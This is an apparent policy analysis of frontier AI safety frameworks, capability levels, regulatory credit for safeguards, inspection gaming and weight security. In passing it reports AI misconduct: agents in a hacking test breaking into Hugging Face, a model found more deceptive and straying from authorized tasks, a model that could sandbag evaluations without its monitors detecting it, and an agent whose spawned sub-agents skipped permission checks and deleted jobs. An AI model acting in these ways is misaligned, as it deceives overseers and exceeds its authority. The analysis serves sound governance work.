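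1. The developer tests the model in a way that brings out everything it can do, with refusals and filters out of the way.
2. It compares the results with its thresholds and assigns a capability level.
3. It adds the safeguards that the level calls for, against both misuse and theft of the weights.
4. It judges whether the remaining risk is low enough for release, and holds the model back if not.

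The level therefore reflects inherent risk, and residual risk matters only for the release decision.

If tests show that the hypothetical model from the first section crosses the weapons threshold, all three of its releases have the same capability level. The developer could try to justify the API release with its classifiers and the vetted release with its identity checks. It would struggle to justify publishing the weights, because it would then lose both safeguards.

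Thresholds based on how much a model helps attackers also need a baseline for comparison. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its own with a world without generative AI. These fixed baselines keep a model's level stable, whereas if the baseline were whatever is available today, a rival's careless release could lower a model's level because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Meta's framework is more exposed to this problem because its thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack.

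Microsoft's framework gives its lowest rating for weapons risk to a model that "does not respond" to questions about weapons attacks. Read literally, this definition would give that rating even to a capable model that refuses to answer. Microsoft also commits to bringing out a model's full capabilities in testing, which should prevent this, but a legislator who copied only the definition would accidentally let a safeguard lower a model's rating.

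### The three main frameworks

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was at version 3.0 when METR made its comparison in December 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the most recent of the three, and its version 3.4 has been in effect since July.

| Developer | Capability levels | Safeguards for release | Security of the weights | Who decides |
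|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Controls during development, from High upward | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment | Enough to support a written case that the risk is acceptable | A recommended standard for each level | An internal governance body |
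| Anthropic | Thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research | For known weapons: classifiers, access controls and continual testing for jailbreaks | From precautions against opportunistic theft to defense against well-resourced attackers | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

OpenAI's High level covers capabilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and its Critical level covers those that could create unprecedented kinds of threat. A High model needs safeguards against misuse by the time it is released, while a Critical model also needs safeguards during development. This applies even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model, because a thief could use it to do damage, or the model could do damage itself from inside the company.

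Google DeepMind defines its capability levels as the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". Governments used almost the same language for inherent risk at the Seoul summit.

Anthropic's policy used to follow the common design closely. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the original version required specific safeguards at each capability level and committed the company to pause if it could not implement them in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could help create novel biological weapons, for example, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably jailbreak the model or steal it. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally, because it believes that if careful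 developers stop while careless ones continue, the least careful will set the pace.

Residual risk matters more in Anthropic's current policy than in the other two. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report in which it estimates the risk left after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits of its models justify that risk. The company may also argue that its models add little to the risk that other developers already impose. If that argument is a major reason for a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

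This flexibility makes the policy harder to copy into law. A regulator can check whether a developer has installed the classifiers a level requires, but it would have much more trouble reviewing a company's judgment that a model's benefits to the world outweigh a small chance of catastrophe.

### The EU Code's tiers

The EU's Code of Practice brings the common design closer to a legal duty. Developers that sign it must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier above anything the model has reached. Under Measure 4.1, they must define the tiers by capabilities but may add risk estimates or the model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave. Safeguards could therefore influence a tier to some extent, since developers can take them into account when estimating risk.

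METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) ties safeguards to an example tier for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if it succeeds half the time at hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The developer must secure such a model's weights against most malicious attackers before training it. Before release, the developer must also check the identity of anyone who wants access to the advanced hacking capabilities. METR warns that these safeguards may not be sufficient and says developers can choose others.

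Whatever the tier, the developer may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. It must also repeat the full assessment of its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this repeat if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, such as an earlier one that has been through the full process, for every systemic risk it has identified. The developer also doesn't need independent outside evaluators for any individual risk where the comparison holds.

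To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin. It also must not differ in any other way that could foreseeably raise the risk, such as having weaker safeguards. Suppose the developer of the invented model releases a smaller, cheaper version through the same API with the same classifiers. If this version does worse on all the relevant tests, it could well qualify. If the developer published its weights instead, it would no longer have the classifiers and probably wouldn't qualify.

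This exception is the closest the EU comes to giving regulatory credit for safeguards. The model stays in its class, but the developer has less to do. However, strong safeguards only help preserve the comparison with the reference model. A model that is clearly more capable than the reference cannot qualify by having better filters, so the exception is of little use to frontier developers.

The Code also exempts models from its security requirements if they are less capable than a model that anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little from stealing them. Whether a model is exempt therefore depends on what other companies have released.

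### What a "Critical" rating required of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a useful test of the design because it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

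On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in a model still under development. Its Preparedness Framework gave it little guidance on how to respond. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that the 2025 version did not yet specify responses to the Critical level.

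OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, during development, the company required its strictest isolation for any work involving Astra and left many training and testing jobs paused until they met the new standard. It also began monitoring the model whenever it used tools. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Some of these measures were also a response to a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

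By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. To release it, the company had to address both deliberate misuse and harmful actions by the model itself.

- Against misuse, it trained the model to refuse more reliably. In tests with jailbreak attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring were further layers, and accounts that looked risky got a version that refused more.
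- Against unauthorized actions, it extended its internal monitoring to customers' use of the model with tools, with the power to stop a task automatically.
- It limited the most advanced hacking capabilities to a small group of testers at first, and planned to extend them to defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the Safety Advisory Group reviewed an internal report on the safeguards and made a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then found the safeguards sufficient, and the company released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after its first warning. The model's rating remained Critical for everyone, from the public to the testers with the fewest restrictions.

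In December, the UK's AI Security Institute published outside evidence that bears on the rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the hardest simulated company network the institute has built, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, the institute had reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. It said the new results "highlight a rapid advance in cyber capability" since then.

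The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect what a member of the public could do with the models. Switching them off was the right method for assigning a level, but the test was also easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

Another outside test, by the security firm Irregular, was less clear. Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest. OpenAI's own experts, however, had watched the model break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

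Both conditions for the Critical level refer to hardened systems, so this disagreement bears directly on whether a model meets the definition. The testers may have disagreed only because they chose different targets. But a developer that wanted to avoid the rating could have quoted Irregular's finding and argued that its model was only High. OpenAI voluntarily took the more cautious view, but more developers would probably argue for the lower rating if Critical carried legal duties.

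### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next model in the series. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

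The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was apparently its behavior, not an unexpected rise in capability, so a framework based only on capability would have missed it. OpenAI's framework also requires evidence of good alignment, as well as filters against misuse, before the release of a highly capable model, and this requirement exposed the problem. Two models can therefore have the same capabilities and the same level while only one is fit to release.

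This is also the best evidence that such a framework can lead a developer to give up something valuable, since OpenAI dropped a planned product in a very competitive market. But the public accounts describe a decision the company made by its own standards, and they do not show what it would have done if the results had been slightly better or a rival had been about to overtake it.

### Using the design in law

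A law built this way would avoid the circularity described in the previous section. The duty to have safeguards would depend on what the model can do without them, so a developer could not end the duty by fulfilling it. The designation would change if the model gained or lost capabilities, perhaps through further training, but not if the developer improved a classifier.

The design also partly addresses the complaint that careful and careless developers get the same label. Both would get it, but only the careful developer could release its model, which for most companies is worth far more than a lighter reporting schedule. The complaint still partly holds once both developers have met the standard, because one whose safeguards far exceed it gets nothing extra.

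Capability levels would also match a developer's duties to a model's dangers more closely than a compute trigger does. A model that is highly skilled at hacking but poor at biology would need strong safeguards only against cyber misuse. But capability levels could not entirely replace the compute trigger, because test results come so late. OpenAI had its first evidence of Critical capability less than a month before release, so a regulator relying on such evidence alone would have had very little time to prepare.

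The tests are a weak point. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of the material in training, so it wrote a new test with 20 newer flaws. Developers will have to keep replacing tests as models master them or learn the answers, whereas a test named in a law tends to stay there for years.

A model might also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this in evaluations, the model could do so without its monitors detecting it. There is no sign that it did this in the tests that determined its level, which it passed with high scores. But a low score from a future model would be weaker evidence of limited capability than it looks, and a developer seeking a lower level would rely on low scores.

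A law could handle some of this doubt by treating a model as belonging to the higher level until the developer can rule that level out, as OpenAI did in August. The EU's rebuttable presumption similarly places the burden of proof on the developer. The drawback is that some harmless models would stay at the higher level for months while their developers gathered evidence.

The larger difficulty is that developers currently write the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether their own safeguards are good enough. Thresholds also differ between developers. Anthropic's current table has no separate row for cyberattacks, so hacking ability that OpenAI would rate Critical might not cross any of Anthropic's thresholds. Developers can also revise their frameworks, including to weaken them.

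Existing laws only partly reduce this freedom. California requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so violating their own framework has legal consequences, but they still choose the thresholds. The EU's Code also lets developers set the tiers, though it requires them to cover cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal obligations, has tiers for all four. Loss of control and harmful manipulation are not among the three categories in its Preparedness Framework, which suggests that the law has already widened what the company assesses.

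Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are adequate. It notes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. A legal version would need common thresholds, testers who do not depend on the developer for their income, and an authority able to overrule the developer's decision to release.

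That authority would still have to judge whether the safeguards work, which is as difficult as it would be under a rule that let safeguards lower a model's designation. But if the regulator overrated a model's classifiers and allowed its release, the model would stay in its class, and the developer would still have to report incidents and keep testing, which would give the regulator a chance to discover its mistake.

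## The incentive case for credit, and how credit can be gamed

Under a compute trigger, a developer gets no regulatory benefit from safeguards that are better than the law requires. Supporters of regulatory credit want to change this, because a company that benefits from better safeguards is more likely to pay for them. The main danger is that a company may get the same credit for safeguards that only look effective.

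### What a compute-only rule rewards

If the developer of the hypothetical model spent $20 million a year on a better misuse classifier, its regulatory duties would stay the same. It could get lighter duties only by training its next model with less compute, or by counting the compute in a way that kept the total under the threshold.

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), by the model developer Cohere, warns that a compute threshold could lead developers to game the number instead of reducing risk. It compares such a threshold to judging the danger of electricity by wattage, without asking whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. The paper suggests adding other criteria, such as safety benchmarks and the setting in which people will use the model.

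Counting training compute leaves some room for gaming. A regulator has to decide, for example, whether to include the compute that generated synthetic training data, or the compute lost when a training run failed and had to restart. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that such questions have many possible answers, and that developers may have an incentive to exploit them to stay just below a threshold. So a regulator that refuses to give credit for safeguards or release mode still has to deal with gaming.

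Credit could also encourage developers to fund safety research. Only the developer can lead the work of making its models resistant to jailbreaks and monitoring their use, and the research often needs computing power that could go to new products. A safety team would have an easier time securing that computing power if its work also reduced the company's legal costs.

Regulators would benefit too if they could spend less time on low-risk releases. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. An agency with a few dozen inspectors could not examine them all closely.

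Finally, credit would steer developers toward release modes in which safeguards are hard to remove. A company that publishes its model's weights would rarely qualify for credit. Some people would see this as a drawback, since open models help researchers and smaller competitors.

### Protection from lawsuits, and smaller fines

Most of the concrete proposals reward developers with something other than a lighter designation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protection from tort liability, the legal responsibility to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed. A government commission would license private certifiers, and developers could choose to have one audit their safety and security every year. If a developer passed, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model could not sue the developer.

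The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers, or harm from a model that escaped during the developer's own testing. Ball also describes weaker versions. One would cover only incidents below a set size, such as $500 million in property damage. Another would have courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim shows otherwise.

Ball compares AI to the telephone network, since victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. The comparison is imperfect because a misuse classifier does something close to listening to calls and refusing to connect the fraudulent ones, which a phone company does not normally do.

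California considered a version of this plan in SB 813. The bill first made certification a defense against claims for injury or property damage, except where the misconduct was intentional. In its analysis of the bill, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that certified developers would have little economic reason to look for new dangers, and it expected a "check-the-box" approach to safety. The bill's author then replaced the defense with a presumption of due care that victims could rebut.

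Governor Newsom signed a much weaker bill in September 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that meets the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Developers do not have to hire a verifier, and those that do will mainly gain useful evidence and perhaps a better reputation.

A bill proposed in Illinois would require less of developers. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), it would protect a developer from liability for critical harms if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements would also be enough. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The law professor Gabriel Weil told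 Munis that the bill offered "near total protection" in return for a very weak requirement.

This is a poor form of credit, because publishing a safety protocol does not show that the safeguards in it work. In July, Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 and gives them no immunity for passing.

The EU offers a smaller reward. When the European Commission sets a fine, it can treat a developer's adherence to the Code of Practice as a mitigating factor. This helps only developers that have broken the rules, and the reduction has no fixed size, so its value to a company deciding whether to spend more on safeguards is hard to estimate.

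### When honest safeguards pay better

A simple model with invented figures, in millions of dollars a year, shows when credit would reward the right behavior. Real safeguards cost 20 and always pass the regulator's inspection. Imitation safeguards cost 2 and pass with probability q, but they do much less against a determined attacker. A developer that passes gets lighter duties, which save it 30.

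Without credit, a developer that cares only about these costs will not buy real safeguards, since it would lose 20. With credit, it gains 30 − 20 = 10. Imitation safeguards bring an average gain of 30q − 2. Real safeguards therefore pay better only if

10 > 30q − 2, which means q < 0.4.

With credit, a developer gains more on average from imitation safeguards than from real ones if the imitation passes more than 40% of the time. A penalty of 50 for being caught lowers the average gain from imitation to 30q − 50(1 − q) − 2, or 80q − 52, where q is the probability that the imitation passes. Real safeguards then have the higher average gain as long as q is below 0.775.

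The penalty needed to make honesty pay rises steeply as the inspection gets worse:

| Chance that the imitation passes | Penalty at which the two options pay equally |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0 |
| 60% | 15 |
| 80% | 60 |
| 90% | 150 |
| 95% | 330 |
| 99% | 1,770 |

Real safeguards will sometimes fail an inspection too. If they pass with probability r, and every failure brings the same penalty, they pay better than imitations when

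(saving + penalty) × (r − q) > extra cost of real safeguards.

The extra cost here is 18. The gap between r and q must exceed 0.6 with no penalty and 0.225 with a penalty of 50. If the inspection cannot distinguish between the two, the gap is zero and no penalty is large enough.

Very large penalties can also deter honest developers. If real safeguards pass 90% of the time and each failure brings a penalty of 150, a developer that installs them and applies for credit loses 8 on average. Large penalties should therefore apply only to deception, and a developer that fails honestly should just not get the credit.

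### Tuning safeguards to the test

The easiest way to game an inspection is to learn in advance what it tests. If the regulator tests safeguards with a published list of dangerous requests, a developer can train a filter to block everything on the list. This imitation of a safeguard will always pass, however long the list is.

Testing with new requests is much better at telling real safeguards from an imitation. Suppose real safeguards block 99% of new dangerous requests and the imitation blocks 90%, because most attempts are crude. If the regulator tries ten new requests and allows no failures, the real safeguards pass about 90% of the time and the imitation about 35%. Without a penalty, that gap of 0.56 is slightly too small to make real safeguards the developer's better choice. With 100 new requests and up to three failures allowed, the real safeguards pass 98% of the time and the imitation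 less than 1%.

These figures assume that each request is an independent trial. But attackers learn from their failures, and a single good jailbreak may work for many requests. Inspections should therefore include testing by skilled people who can keep adjusting their attacks, as well as a list of prompts.

If a developer could take the ten-request test three times, the imitation would pass at least once about 72% of the time. A regulator could limit the number of attempts and make developers explain what they changed after each failure.

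It also has to keep the requests secret while letting outsiders judge whether the test is any good. California's SB 813 requires designated verifiers to report summaries of their methods but lets them redact details for reasons such as public safety. That seems a reasonable compromise, although outsiders won't be able to check the redacted parts.

### Safeguards that work only during the inspection

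A company might go as far as designing its product to cheat a regulator's test. For several years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on for the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

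Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the deception by measuring emissions as the cars drove on ordinary roads. US regulators publicly accused Volkswagen in September 2015, and the scandal eventually cost the company more than €30 billion. The risk of such a large penalty had not deterred Volkswagen, presumably because people there thought they were unlikely to be caught. This is roughly the situation in the bottom row of the table.

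An AI developer could do much the same with less effort, because it controls its own misuse classifiers. It could apply strict filters to the inspector's account and loose ones to everyone else's, or tighten the filters for the week of the audit.

This could even happen by accident if a developer gives risky-looking accounts a version that refuses more, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. An inspector who sends hundreds of dangerous requests will look risky, and may therefore test stricter safeguards than a patient attacker would face.

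Inspectors could do the equivalent of the road test by opening many ordinary accounts without telling the developer and spreading their requests across them. They could also compare the filter settings during the inspection with those in the developer's records for the rest of the year. The developer could falsify those records, but more employees would then have to know about the fraud, and any of them might report it. These checks would also help catch developers that weaken their safeguards after getting credit.

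### Choosing a friendly certifier

If developers can choose who inspects them, certifiers have a commercial reason to be lenient. The California Senate Judiciary Committee raised this problem about SB 813, and noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his similar plan.

Ball's answer is to make leniency risky for a certifier's customers. If the government found a certifier negligent, it could revoke the certifier's license, and every developer the certifier had approved would lose its protection. Careful developers would then want to avoid a certifier known for going easy on careless ones. Ball admits that this penalty is crude. A government might hesitate to use it if most of the industry relied on the same certifier.

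The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would also let the largest developers choose their own licensed verifier. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, defends this system by arguing that verifiers would compete for a good reputation, since developers would avoid one that was slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer looking for an easy pass would also like a fast, cheap verifier, so the threat of losing a license probably matters more than competition for reputation. One useful protection in the bill is that the verifier must send its findings to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot hide a bad report.

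*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group ARI, has a more thorough answer. Government examiners would do all the inspections at first. If a good market of private verifiers emerged, each developer would eventually have two for each type of risk, one it chose and one the government assigned. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. Developers would pay into a fund that the regulator ran and used to pay the verifiers, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from any one developer.

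The second verifier is the most valuable part of this plan because it lets the regulator notice leniency. Existing state laws are weaker. California bars verifiers from accepting payment that depends on their findings, and Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, but under either rule a verifier can still hope to be hired again next year.

There may also be too few good verifiers. The trade group NetChoice, in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), argued that neither developers nor the auditing profession could feasibly meet the bill's audit requirement. ARI, which wants stricter oversight, also says that no healthy market for verifiers exists yet. A credit scheme that started before such a market existed would have to rely on government testers or on whoever was available.

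### Splitting one model into several products

A developer could put excellent safeguards on its chatbot, get credit for them, and sell the same model to software companies through an API with hardly any filters. Even if 95% of customers used the chatbot, serious attackers would go to the API. The average quality of the safeguards would therefore be a poor measure of the risk.

The wording of a law can make credit easier to game. Early amendments to California's SB 813 would have had certifiers approve particular models and applications rather than whole companies. A developer could then have submitted its safest product and left the others uncertified. That is acceptable if the credit covers only the certified product, but not if it also reduces the duties for the underlying model.

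The simplest response is to base a model's credit on its least protected access route. This rule should count customer vetting as a safeguard. Otherwise, a developer would lose credit for giving vetted security researchers a version with fewer filters.

Developers could also split a capability between models. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software, so one model might plan a cyberattack and another write the code, with neither looking especially dangerous alone. Inspectors would need to test the combination that customers can use.

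Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate the company as a whole, which makes it less useful to divide a model into products, though a company might split itself up instead. King points out that the FRONTIER Act's top tier covers only companies with both high revenue and high spending, so one that spends $10 billion on research before it has much to sell would escape it. A large developer might also escape it by putting its research and sales in separate subsidiaries, unless the law combines the figures for related companies.

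### Whether developers need another reward

Liability and reputation make a credit scheme harder to game. Suppose that avoiding lawsuits and keeping customers who care about safety is worth 15 a year in the model above, and that only real safeguards bring these benefits. Without credit, a developer still loses 5 by using real safeguards. With credit, it gains 25, which is more than it would gain from imitations unless they pass more than 90% of the time.

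If the same benefits were worth 25, the developer would buy real safeguards even without credit. Giving credit would then reduce oversight somewhat without making anyone safer.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee considers liability a direct financial incentive to take precautions. Ball thinks it works badly, because very few cases reach trial, juries award very different sums for similar harms, and only about half the money reaches the victims. The incentive from liability is also weakest for the largest disasters, since a company cannot pay out more than it has. Reputation is a limited incentive too, because the people harmed by misuse are often not the developer's customers.

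Credit therefore has some role in dealing with catastrophic risks, but protection from lawsuits is a bad form of it. Such protection gives developers one reason to build real safeguards but removes another, the threat of being sued. ARI's plan avoids this problem because no inspection result gives a developer immunity or even a presumption in its favor. Credit in the form of lighter reporting duties would also leave liability in place.

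### Who can afford to prove it

Large companies would find it easiest to get credit, because much of the cost of proving that safeguards work is the same whatever the company's size. Suppose the evidence costs any developer 8 a year. The large developer in the model would still gain 2 (30 − 20 − 8). A smaller one that spends 6 on safeguards and would save 10 through lighter duties would lose 4, so it would keep the full duties even if its safeguards were just as good.

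High thresholds exclude most small companies for now, so the unfairness would mainly affect mid-sized developers. It will matter more as computing gets cheaper and more companies cross the thresholds. Developers of open-weight models of any size would face a further disadvantage.

A regulator could reduce the cost by providing shared tests and charging fees in proportion to revenue. It could also accept evidence that a developer has already produced for another authority, as SB 813 does for audits that meet its requirements. It should not make the test easier for small companies, because a dangerous model can do as much harm regardless of who built it.

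## Risks that deployment safeguards do not reduce

Deployment safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and account checks on a released product, do little to prevent someone from stealing the model or to stop the model from attacking another company during a test. The inspections described so far test whether a customer can get dangerous help from a released model, so a developer could pass all of them and still have either problem. A regulator that gives credit for deployment safeguards therefore has to keep other duties in place to address these risks.

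### Routes to harm

A model can do serious harm in at least five ways, and a filter on public use blocks only some of them.

| How the harm comes about | Does a filter on public use stand in the way? |
|---|---|
| A customer asks the model for help with an attack | Yes, unless the customer gets around it |
| A customer's agent does something harmful that the customer did not ask for | Partly, if the developer also monitors what agents do |
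| Someone steals the weights | No |
| Staff, contractors or automated agents inside the company misuse the model | Only if the developer runs the same filter internally |
| The model does damage during training or testing | Usually not, because testers often switch the filter off |

The earlier example, in which safeguards cut the number of successful attackers from 200 a year to four, covers only the first row. Estimating the total remaining risk would also require figures for the other rows.

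Anthropic also lists preventing theft and preventing dangerous use as separate goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The second goal covers use inside the company as well as by customers.

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights, like someone who downloads an open-weight model, faces no classifiers or account monitoring and can remove the model's refusals with further training. At the prices used earlier, all of the hypothetical model's fine-tuning would cost about $360,000, and removing the refusals should cost only a fraction of that.

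*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that someone who stole a model's weights would need only two other things to run the model. One is enough computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The other is the model's architecture, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights.

Better deployment safeguards may make stealing a model's weights more attractive, as developers check customers more strictly and close other ways of using the model without safeguards. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report, lists this among the reasons Anthropic expects weight security to get harder. A law that relaxed security requirements in return for good classifiers would therefore do so as the motive for theft grew.

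Deployment safeguards do help against distillation, in which someone imitates a model by training another model on its answers. Distillation requires many answers, so a developer can look for accounts that collect them. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and makes the imitation better at high-risk tasks. It calls its defenses "not yet highly robust".

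### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing model weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and armed break-ins. It defined five security levels by the kinds of attackers a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
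| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions in the world, in their top-priority operations |

Each level adds measures to those of the level below it. At SL2, a company keeps the weights only on servers and never on an employee's laptop. At SL3, few people have access, and they work through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

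That limit works because models are large. At two bytes per parameter, the hypothetical model's weights take up 800 gigabytes. A thief could copy them in a little over two hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need more than nine days at one megabyte a second, which would give the security team much longer to notice.

RAND offers the scale as guidance, not a compliance standard, and developers rarely say where they are on it. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, an expert guesses that most leading developers are finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that a few may have started on SL4.

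According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic designed its current protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They do not cover sophisticated insiders or states with new methods of attack, and Anthropic says no frontier developer's protections do. These protections would put Anthropic near SL3 against outsiders. Comparable statements from OpenAI and Google DeepMind were not easy to find.

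Anthropic has also narrowed its security standard. Its policy originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. In May 2025, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, calling the revision minor. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how it put the standard into effect that same month, along with a separate one for deployment. A developer can therefore strengthen its filters and relax its security goals at almost the same time.

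The current policy recommends more for the industry as a whole, including SL4 security and protection against all insiders, even the chief executive, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The EU's Code of Practice sets a lower minimum. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that signatories must aim to stop insiders and non-state outside attackers. The Code counts a model that tries to copy out its own weights as an insider.

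If no developer can reliably keep a determined state out of its systems, a regulator should take seriously what a model could do if such a state obtained it. The quality of the filters on the public version does not affect this inherent risk.

### Use inside the company

Staff and automated agents may use a model before customers do and with fewer restrictions, and some models never reach customers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos, its most capable line. That model has no public interface, so a regulator could not judge it by its public filters.

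A developer may have good filters but not run them on everyone's chats. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the chats of contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, according to ai.rud.is, and only the contracting firms had vetted them.

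The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the log of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of concerning misuse, which is reassuring, but less so than a working log would have been. An inspector who tested the public API during those eleven months might have found nothing wrong.

Agents can cause damage even when no one intends harm. In another case that ai.rud.is describes, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

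### The law on internal use

California's SB 53 applies once a developer begins training a large enough model, whether or not it releases the model. Kodama and Chen explain that large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summary is due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

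The developer's summaries give the state some information about models that the public never sees. But they cover only what the developer has assessed, and an incident can begin and end between two summaries.

The rules on reporting incidents partly fill that gap. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, and 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But unauthorized access to weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a theft if the thief has not yet used the model. The EU's Code is stricter and requires signatories to report a theft of weights within five days.

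It is less clear whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that a company only uses internally. Andrš raises the question because of the July incident at OpenAI, and thinks the Act may cover such a model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they reach the market, so a developer could argue that its internal model is still at that stage.

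That argument is good for a model that has been in testing for a few weeks, but much weaker for one that has been used for a year to write the company's software. Recital 97 of the Act also suggests a limit, since it excludes purely internal uses only if they are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a public chatbot might not meet the first condition.

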